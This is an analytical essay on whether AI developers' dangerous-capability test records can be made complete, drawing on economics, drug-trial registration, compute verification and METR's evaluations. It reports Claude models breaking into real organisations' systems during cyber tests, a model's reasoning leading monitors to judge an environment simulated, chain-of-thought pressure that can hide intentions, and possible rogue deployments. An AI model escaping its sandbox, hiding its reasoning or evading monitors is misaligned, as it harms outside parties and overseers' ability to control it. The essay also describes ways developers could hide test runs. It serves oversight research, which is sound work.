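An AI developer seeks approval instead of a conviction. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The test that wins the developer the most approvals passes every safe model and three in seven unsafe ones. The regulator would approve 60% of models, and half of those would be unsafe, even if every log were signed, complete and public.

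A developer could choose such a test without intending to mislead, because a test that allows one attempt, leaves out a debugger or covers only single programs is cheaper to run. It also lets more of the dangerous models pass. The regulator can know all this and still approve the model, because a pass raises its confidence just enough for approval.

The regulator can limit the damage by demanding more confidence. A developer that has to meet a higher standard also has to choose a stricter test:

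| Confidence the regulator requires | Unsafe models that pass the developer's best test | Models approved | Unsafe models among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Safe models still get approved under the higher standard, because the developer's best test passes all of them in every row. But the higher standard works only if a stricter test exists. If the best available test passes every safe model but also 20% of unsafe ones, a pass gives 68% confidence that a model is safe, and a regulator that requires 90% would approve nothing.

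To set a high standard, the regulator also needs to know how often an unsafe model would pass, which the score alone doesn't show. The regulator could ask the developer to run the same test on a model that already has the dangerous ability. If that model passes as harmless, a pass by the new model is very weak evidence that it is harmless.

All-or-nothing decisions give the developer part of its advantage. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a rational judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the judge's initial belief. In their example, the judge's belief in guilt falls to zero in 40% of cases and rises to 50% in the other 60%, for an average of 30%. The prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the belief falls to zero. If a regulator instead relaxed its restrictions in exact proportion to its confidence,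 and the developer's profits rose in the same proportion, no choice of test would improve the developer's average result. AI safety policies mostly use thresholds, partly because decisions such as whether to release a model are hard to make by degrees.

Drug regulation prevents a company from choosing a new trial design after seeing the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that companies must submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance, and that departing from it makes the study invalid. They also mention that tobacco companies commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. A sponsor can still choose a study that is unlikely to find much, even if the design is fixed and an independent laboratory runs it.

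### Do people read silence as bad news?

All of these models assume that the overseer reasons perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In a simple game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed about the information they hadn't seen.

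Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, contrary to the theory of unravelling, which predicts that they would disclose almost everything. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

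A made-up version of the game shows how this benefits the sender. The secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver earns more for a guess close to the secret, and the sender earns more for a high guess. A fully sceptical receiver would respond to silence by guessing 1, so the sender would never gain by hiding the number. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 3, 4 or 5 disclose it and those with a 1 or 2 stay silent. The silent senders' numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess 1 point too high. Their guess is below 3, the average of all five numbers, so they do treat silence as bad news, but they underestimate how bad it is.

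The senders hid bad news because they expected a lenient response, and the accuracy of that expectation suggests that they weren't withholding by mistake. A developer with experience of how regulators or journalists read its reports could learn to expect the same leniency without ever deciding to deceive anyone.

Professional overseers may do better than participants in an experiment, since they know the industry and have more at stake. But their task is also harder, because the participants knew that information was missing, whereas someone reading a model report may not notice a missing test. Overseers also seldom find out what an unreported run showed, so they have little opportunity to learn how suspicious to be.

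### Developers who don't know the answer themselves

The apple seller can look in the box, but an AI developer often can't be sure what its model can do, because a low score may come from weak elicitation or from a model that recognised the test. Even if a sceptical overseer got the developer to reveal everything, the overseer would learn only what the developer knows. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was disclosing its own uncertainty, so more scepticism could not have produced a firmer answer at that point.

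Kamenica and Gentzkow's model fits this situation better than the apple market, because the prosecutor starts out knowing no more than the judge. A developer's ignorance therefore doesn't protect the overseer, who has to consider which tests the developer chose to run rather than which results it hid.

Assuming the worst is also less practical with AI. At worst, a box of apples is empty and the buyer loses the price of the box. Nobody knows the worst an untested model could do, and an overseer that assumed every omission hid a catastrophe would approve nothing. Some omissions protect the public by keeping useful details from attackers, and others protect trade secrets. Dye's 1985 paper sets aside information whose release could change a firm's future earnings, because firms' reasons for rarely disclosing such information are easier to explain. Much of what an AI developer knows about its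 model is of this kind.

Scepticism has an effect only if the overseer can act on it. Grossman's buyer can refuse to pay. A member of the public who distrusts a model report can't stop the release, and neither can a regulator that must first prove the model is dangerous.

Developers may also hide less than the models predict. Grossman deliberately excluded repeat business from his model, but AI companies deal with the same overseers at every release and may benefit from a reputation for candour. Developers do publish unfavourable findings. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and in September it concluded that Astra did.

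Another weakness is that nobody knows how often unsafe models pass a real safety test. If the figure were 60% instead of the 20% assumed in these examples, a pass from a single run would raise the probability of safety from 50% to 90/150, or 60%. A pass picked from five runs of a test with the 20% figure gives the same probability. An overseer who was certain that the developer had run the test only once would still need to know which figure was right.

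## Can the record of test runs be made complete?

To confirm that a developer ran a test only once, an overseer needs evidence that there were no other runs, which a signature on the submitted log can't provide. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would need a rule for which runs count and a way to record them that doesn't depend on the developer reporting them. It would also need some reason to believe that no run took place outside the recording system.

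Even defining which runs count is hard, because engineers try a test on a few tasks to see whether the tools load, stop runs halfway, and test versions of a model that they will never release. If the regulator counts only finished runs on the final version, a developer can keep a run off the record by stopping it when the model is close to solving its 25th task. A safer rule would count every attempt by any version of the model at any of the 100 tasks.

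### Committing to a plan

Preregistration means publishing a test plan, and how the developer will interpret the results, before the results exist. The hypothetical developer's plan might read like this:

> We will run the 100 tasks three times on the release version, with a debugger and ten attempts per task, and report the average. We will repeat a run only if more than 2% of tool calls fail, whatever the score. A solution copied from a leaked file counts as a success. If the average is 25 or more, we will add the safeguards.

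Without the plan, each of these choices could depend on the score. The rule about tool calls, for example, stops the developer from looking for malfunctions only after an unwelcome result.

Developers seem most reluctant to say in advance what results would change their conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* found that none of the three company reports it examined gave concrete conditions for reaching a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, but not how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. The paper accepts that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it hard to register a fixed formula. It suggests that they publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, which they could later revise. This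 is weaker than a commitment, but readers could at least compare the results with what the company had said beforehand.

Preregistration can miss runs that take place before the developer registers a plan. The developer could run the test 27 times in private, find a set-up that gives a low score, and register a plan for the 28th run. The regulator can make such rehearsals less useful by drawing new tasks after the developer has registered the plan. If the model's true success rate is 30% and it scored 21 in private by luck, its expected score on 100 new tasks is still 30, and the chance of a single run scoring below 25 is back to 11%. Rehearsals could still help the developer choose a weaker version of the model or a set-up that hides its ability.

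### What registration did for drug trials

Medicine has much more experience with this problem. Drug companies have to report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved, so the agency's files are close to a complete record. Erick Turner and colleagues used them to check the medical journals in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They took the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching publications. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises what they found:

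| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them positive. According to the FDA, only 51% of the 74 trials were positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

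In an update under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, new rules required companies to register trials and report the results. All 15 positive trials had appeared in journals in a form that agreed with the FDA's verdict, but only seven of the 15 negative ones had. That was still better than the 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. For one of the newer drugs, vilazodone, the journals contained two trials, both positive, while the FDA's files also contained five negative ones. The update gives no public registry number for any of those five, so they seem to have been missing from the public register too, but the company still had to show them to the FDA, which decided on approval.

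Registration may also change what researchers report from the trials they do publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, which meant naming the main outcome beforehand, but none of the earlier ones.

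Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the drop. Other things changed around 2000, including the quality of ordinary heart care, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. But one of their findings suggests registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the drug had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Researchers who were free to choose their main outcome afterwards could have reported almost half of the later trials as successes.

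Publishing a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, however. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's protocol or, if there was no public protocol from before the trial, its registry entry. Although they accepted changes that the article declared, they found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new.

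The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and two journals rejected every letter. All five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles broke. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, so an AI overseer that relies on preregistration would need staff to compare the plans with the reports, and a way to get errors corrected.

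### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company can't easily hide a large trial, because hundreds of patients, doctors and hospital staff know about it, but one engineer can run an AI test overnight and delete the results in the morning. A trial also takes months or years, so a company can't rehearse it 27 times before registering a plan. And a drug stays the same from one trial to the next, while a developer may produce a new version of its model every week and can argue that tests on last week's version don't count.

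A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, so rules that make false positives less likely work against its bias. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities has the opposite incentive, because finding nothing is the convenient result. A strict plan that allowed only one way of testing the model could therefore make a real danger easier to miss, as the correction for multiple comparisons could in OpenAI's 2024 biology study.

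For such tests, a plan should set a minimum amount of elicitation and let testers do more. If the developer registers ten attempts per task and an engineer later finds a better prompt, the regulator will want to know how the model performs with it.

### Entering each run before its result is known

A run register would cover more than a plan because it includes every run, even those that nobody planned in detail. Before a run starts, the test software would enter the hashes of the model, the tasks and the settings in an append-only log and receive a numbered receipt. When the run ends, the software would add the hash of the evaluation log under the same number. If someone stops the run early, the software would enter the partial log and the reason.

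In the hypothetical case, the regulator would see 27 opening entries and one submitted log. From the number of entries alone, it could work out how much to discount the score of 21. The regulator could also ask for the other 26 logs, and the hashes would prevent the developer from editing them first. If an opening entry had no closing entry, the regulator would see the gap.

A developer could avoid the register by running the test with software that doesn't make entries, leaving out runs that it regards as debugging, or pasting the tasks into an ordinary chat window. An enclave could require a receipt before starting a test, but that would cover only tests inside the enclave. An outside organisation could keep the tasks secret and release them for one registered run at a time, but someone could copy them once they reached the developer's servers.

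An automatic register would still prevent many honest omissions. If the usual test software records runs by default, leaving one out takes a deliberate step.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

A developer can keep its records and still fail to find the relevant ones. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for cases where a Claude model had reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. OpenAI had disclosed such a case two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

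The count of 141,006 was too low. In August, while Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, they found another set of tests with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

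Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic meant to leave anything out. It had full access to its own records, published embarrassing findings, and found the missing transcripts while preparing to show its records to an outsider. Valid signatures on all 141,006 transcripts would not have helped, because the error was in the list of transcripts to search.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

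This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but it depends on both stages working. The initial scan could miss an incident if the transcript contained none of the signs it looked for, and an AI reviewer can misjudge what it reads. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the earlier incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. People could not have reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts instead, because at one minute each, reading them would take one person about 77 working years.

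A run register would have given Anthropic a list to start from only if each entry recorded whether the environment actually had internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that it did, so the register would probably have listed no access.

### Accounting for all the computation

Every run uses computing power, so an overseer could look for missing runs by accounting for everything a data centre does. Researchers developed this idea for international agreements, under which one country might need to check that another isn't secretly training a prohibited model. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, and a verifier checks the registry, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. (One chip-hour is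 one chip working for one hour.)

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into checking the declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, a verifier has to account for everything in the known data centres and also establish that nobody has a hidden one. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

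- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

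These proposals concern projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a test run is tiny by comparison. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and an inspector checks a period of 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. A secret training project that used 2,000 of the chips throughout would take up 20% of the total. If each of the 100 cyberattack tasks uses eight chips for five hours, one run takes 4,000 chip-hours and all 27 runs take 108,000, or 0.5% of the total. Even if the inspector could explain 99% of the data centre's work, the remaining 1% could contain 54 runs.

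A developer could also run the test elsewhere, on chips rented from a cloud company or at a site too small to fall under inspection. A test run also looks much like ordinary use, since the model receives and produces text in both cases. Measuring power or counting chip-hours can't distinguish a cyberattack test from a customer's programming job.

### Capturing everything and judging it later

To find a single run, an overseer would need a record of what the chips were working on. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that could provide one. The system separates capturing the evidence from evaluating it.

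Simple devices called network taps would sit on the cables connecting the AI servers to the outside. They would hash all the traffic without interpreting it, and only the hashes would leave the building. The data centre's owner would keep the original data, or be able to reproduce it, and could add a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contained. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, some trusted by the owner and some by the verifier. The computers would check the data against the hashes, repeat the model's calculations and look for forbidden uses. They would release a verdict only if both sides' computers agreed.

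The main advantage of this separation for test runs is that nobody has to decide in advance which runs are relevant. The taps would hash debugging sessions, abandoned runs and tasks pasted into a chat window along with everything else. A regulator that learned of a suspicious test a year later could have the stored data searched for it, perhaps with better software than existed when the test was run. Similarly, Anthropic could do its second search because it had kept hundreds of millions of transcripts that it had no particular plan to read.

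Random checks can work well against repeated concealment. Suppose the developer hides 26 runs of 100 tasks among 10 million stored records, with one record per task. If the verifier checks 10,000 records at random, it has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 2,600 hidden records. If the developer hides only one run, the chance falls to about 10%. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. Checking a hidden record also helps only if the software recognises it as part of the test, which could be difficult if the developer has reworded the tasks.

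A run could still go unrecorded if it used hardware without taps or a hidden connection that bypasses them. Cankaya therefore assumes guards, inspections and sensors around the building. Deciding how to respond to a mismatch is harder. If the owner can't produce the data for a hash, it has failed the check. But if the repeated calculation gives a different output, the owner may have lied about the workload or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The verifier can't treat every fault as cheating, which would soon wreck the agreement, or accept every excuse, which would deter nobody. Cankaya says the two sides must agree in advance on how to investigate such cases, but doesn't specify a procedure.

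Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes. The paper assumes two hostile governments, each with the world's best hackers. A national regulator dealing with a company might manage with less. It could, for example, require the company to keep its ordinary job records and compare them with the run register, although it would have to trust that nobody had altered them before the company handed them over.

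### What a checklist can expose

Most developers publish far less than any of these systems would require. A reporting standard is an easier way to get more information from them. It lists what a report should contain, so a reader can see what is missing.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting results on chemical and biological benchmarks, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts. Several bear directly on completeness. A report should give the number of runs, describe the elicitation in detail, and state what would have falsified its conclusion and whether the developer had preregistered this. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

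The comparison of three company reports from spring 2025 used this list. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its benchmarks, but only 8 of 22 for another. The report on Claude 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three reports predate STREAM. They all failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included an example question from each test and full details of the elicitation.

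In one case from the comparison, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI did mention that the models had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who knew the answer format could have suspected that the easier version hid a difference between the models, but only the harder version could reveal it.

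Context is often missing too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports for *Audit Cards*, and only seven specified what access and resources the evaluators had. Three gave details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those details mostly concerned people who had taken the tests for comparison with the model. None stated when its findings would become out of date.

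*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of check and applied it to 101,955 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation its scheme calls for, about three of 28 fields. At least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The field for a link to a preregistration was always empty.

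The 10.7% probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The system gets much of its information about benchmarks from automatically generated summaries, which it had for only 211 of the 635. Some of the missing details may be in papers that the software didn't process. Reuel and colleagues also leave decisions made before and during a test, such as pilot runs, to separate preregistration systems, to avoid giving evaluators more forms to fill in. The empty preregistration field is therefore weak evidence of how often developers make plans, but readers of these records still can't check any result against a plan.

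Their more striking finding may be that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, leaving no second source for comparison. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the 5% limit the researchers had set. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since the limit doesn't account for random variation between runs.

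A checklist can show that a field is empty, but not whether a completed field is true. If the hypothetical developer writes "number of runs: 1", the report meets that part of the criterion whether there was one run or 27. Asking for the number still helps, because a developer who could otherwise have left out the other 26 runs must either disclose them or make a false statement, which an employee or a later investigation might disprove.

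A complete report also doesn't mean that the test was good. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM rates the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report that admitted and justified having no review process would get full marks for that item. They also warn that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators often lack, so a long checklist could improve the reports while making the tests worse.

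### Cost, secrecy and unplanned tests

The cost of a more complete record depends mostly on who has to read it. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search would fit in about 15 gigabytes, less than many phones can store. Storing the transcripts themselves takes far more space, and reviewing them requires either AI systems, which make mistakes, or many people. Monitoring a whole data centre is much more expensive. Cankaya's target is for monitoring to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For hardware worth $1 billion, that is up to $100 million, which would be hard to justify only to count test runs.

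Secrecy is easier to deal with, because a developer can publish a hash of its test plan and reveal the plan only after the release, so competitors and attackers learn nothing from it before then. But a hash doesn't show that the plan is any good, and a developer could register several plans and later reveal the one that fits the results. The regulator should see the plans from the start, or at least require the developer to reveal every plan it registered. A public run register would also show how many tests a developer runs and when, which could reveal that a new model is close to release. The developer could give those entries to the regulator alone.

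The most serious drawback may be the loss of informal testing. Engineers learn what a model can do by trying things, and many of the best ideas for elicitation come from unplanned work. If every run needs a formal plan, or if every odd result in the register could reach a regulator, engineers may try fewer things. The register would then be complete but contain less evidence about the model's abilities.

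One way to protect this work is to let engineers enter runs as exploratory, with no plan beyond the settings. The regulator wouldn't accept a low score from such a run as evidence of safety. It could treat a high score as a warning, but shouldn't take it as proof that the model is over the limit. If the model's true average is 21, about one run in five reaches 25 by chance, so a developer that made 27 exploratory runs would almost certainly see at least one such score. Unless the high score is conclusive by itself, the developer should register the set-up that produced it and run it again on new tasks.

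## What can outside evaluators and the law bring to light?

A run register contains only what the developer's software entered in it. An outside evaluator can also ask people questions, and a regulator can sometimes force them to answer. In the hypothetical case, an evaluator who asked the right engineer how often the team had run the test might learn within a minute about the other 26 runs. The developer's terms mostly determine whether the evaluator can meet that engineer and publish the answer.

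### From test access to a desk inside the company

An evaluator with test access sends prompts to a model and reads the replies. It can show that a developer's score was too low, as METR did when it got a much higher score for Claude Sonnet 3.6. It can't see the developer's other runs or how the developer trained the model, so it still needs information from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 can do AI research, it had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests. It based its conclusions mainly on background knowledge about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

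An evaluator with access to internal documents can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read both the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove, and a draft critique by another team at the company.

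METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. A signature on a test log could not establish at least two of them. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that silently lowered a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

In two cases, Anthropic discovered its own mistake because an outsider had asked for something. In the first, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, and its reasoning then looks more innocent than it is. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised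 parts of the report. In the second case, in August 2026, Anthropic found the fourth break-in by a Claude model while assembling transcripts for METR.

The 2025 review also had limits. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR said at the time that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

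For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to stop. Tests of released models alone would have been a poor basis for that conclusion, which depends on what models the companies have internally and how closely the companies monitor them.

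An evaluator working inside a company can find problems that the company doesn't know about and so hasn't documented. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. METR published the Anthropic results in March 2026 and the OpenAI results in October.

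### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands. Evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests go wrong, and they need independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

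A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team's six members can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also provided computers and office space. According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

Five days later METR published a review done on older and much narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a report can notice a weak argument or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but they can't notice an omitted test unless something in the text hints at it. An overseer should check what the reviewers had access to, because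 the label "externally reviewed" would fit both this work and a months-long investigation.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest investigation so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

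Fifteen interviews are a much better check than one. If a tenth of the relevant staff knew that an official answer was wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen person would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and fifteen would have a 79% chance. This assumes that people speak frankly and that the company doesn't influence who gets interviewed.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was a trend in a combined benchmark score, which suggested 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

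Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with full access, METR had to use judgement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

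The investigation also had a gap that was not caused by redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Through its access, METR found a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. The public version, from August, said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

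The public sentence agreed with the private central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. A reader would have had no reason to suspect these omissions, and even fully authenticated benchmark logs wouldn't have revealed them.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low, so the two findings are consistent, but a reader who saw only the first wouldn't know that the threshold may have been crossed.

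### Who decides what the public reads

The companies had different powers over METR's text in each of these projects:

| Published | Subject | What a company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | Rogue deployments at four companies | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | Companies removed some details |
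| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1's research ability | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Acceleration of Anthropic's research | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

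Letting companies leave the four-company project silently could produce the same problem as unreported runs. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left before approving the use of its information, readers would still see a report on four companies. Nothing indicates that this happened, but readers couldn't tell from the report if the worst performer had withdrawn.

A right that a company never uses can still affect what an evaluator writes. METR was unusually open about this in the Frontier Risk Report. Because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices are ordinary editorial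 caution. But an evaluator that owns no shares in a company and takes no payment from it can still depend on it for access. Bot Mutiny notes that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no money for the November assessment, and that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

The case for redaction is serious. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing a company's best methods could speed it up further. Other details would help people misuse a model. A company that expected everything to become public would probably share less.

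Sharing confidential information with an evaluator also gives attackers a second place to steal it from. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers who work with unreleased models use codenames for those models. METR has had two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

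In 2025 METR saw both versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged that the removed passages were small, accurately marked and justified on balance. Of these, only some estimates of training computation and details about the differences between models were material to its assessment. The November redactions were a much bigger loss for readers. Both documents had parts removed, so the useful information was METR's statement of how much its conclusions depended on those parts.

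The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He also urged the US Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators could read the evidence without publishing it, which would help address the company's worry about competitors, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

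### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn from employees as well as documents. An employee may mention that a test behaved strangely, or that a colleague disagreed with the official conclusion, and the evaluator then knows what to ask for. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned, at least in part, how staff communicate with an outside evaluator.

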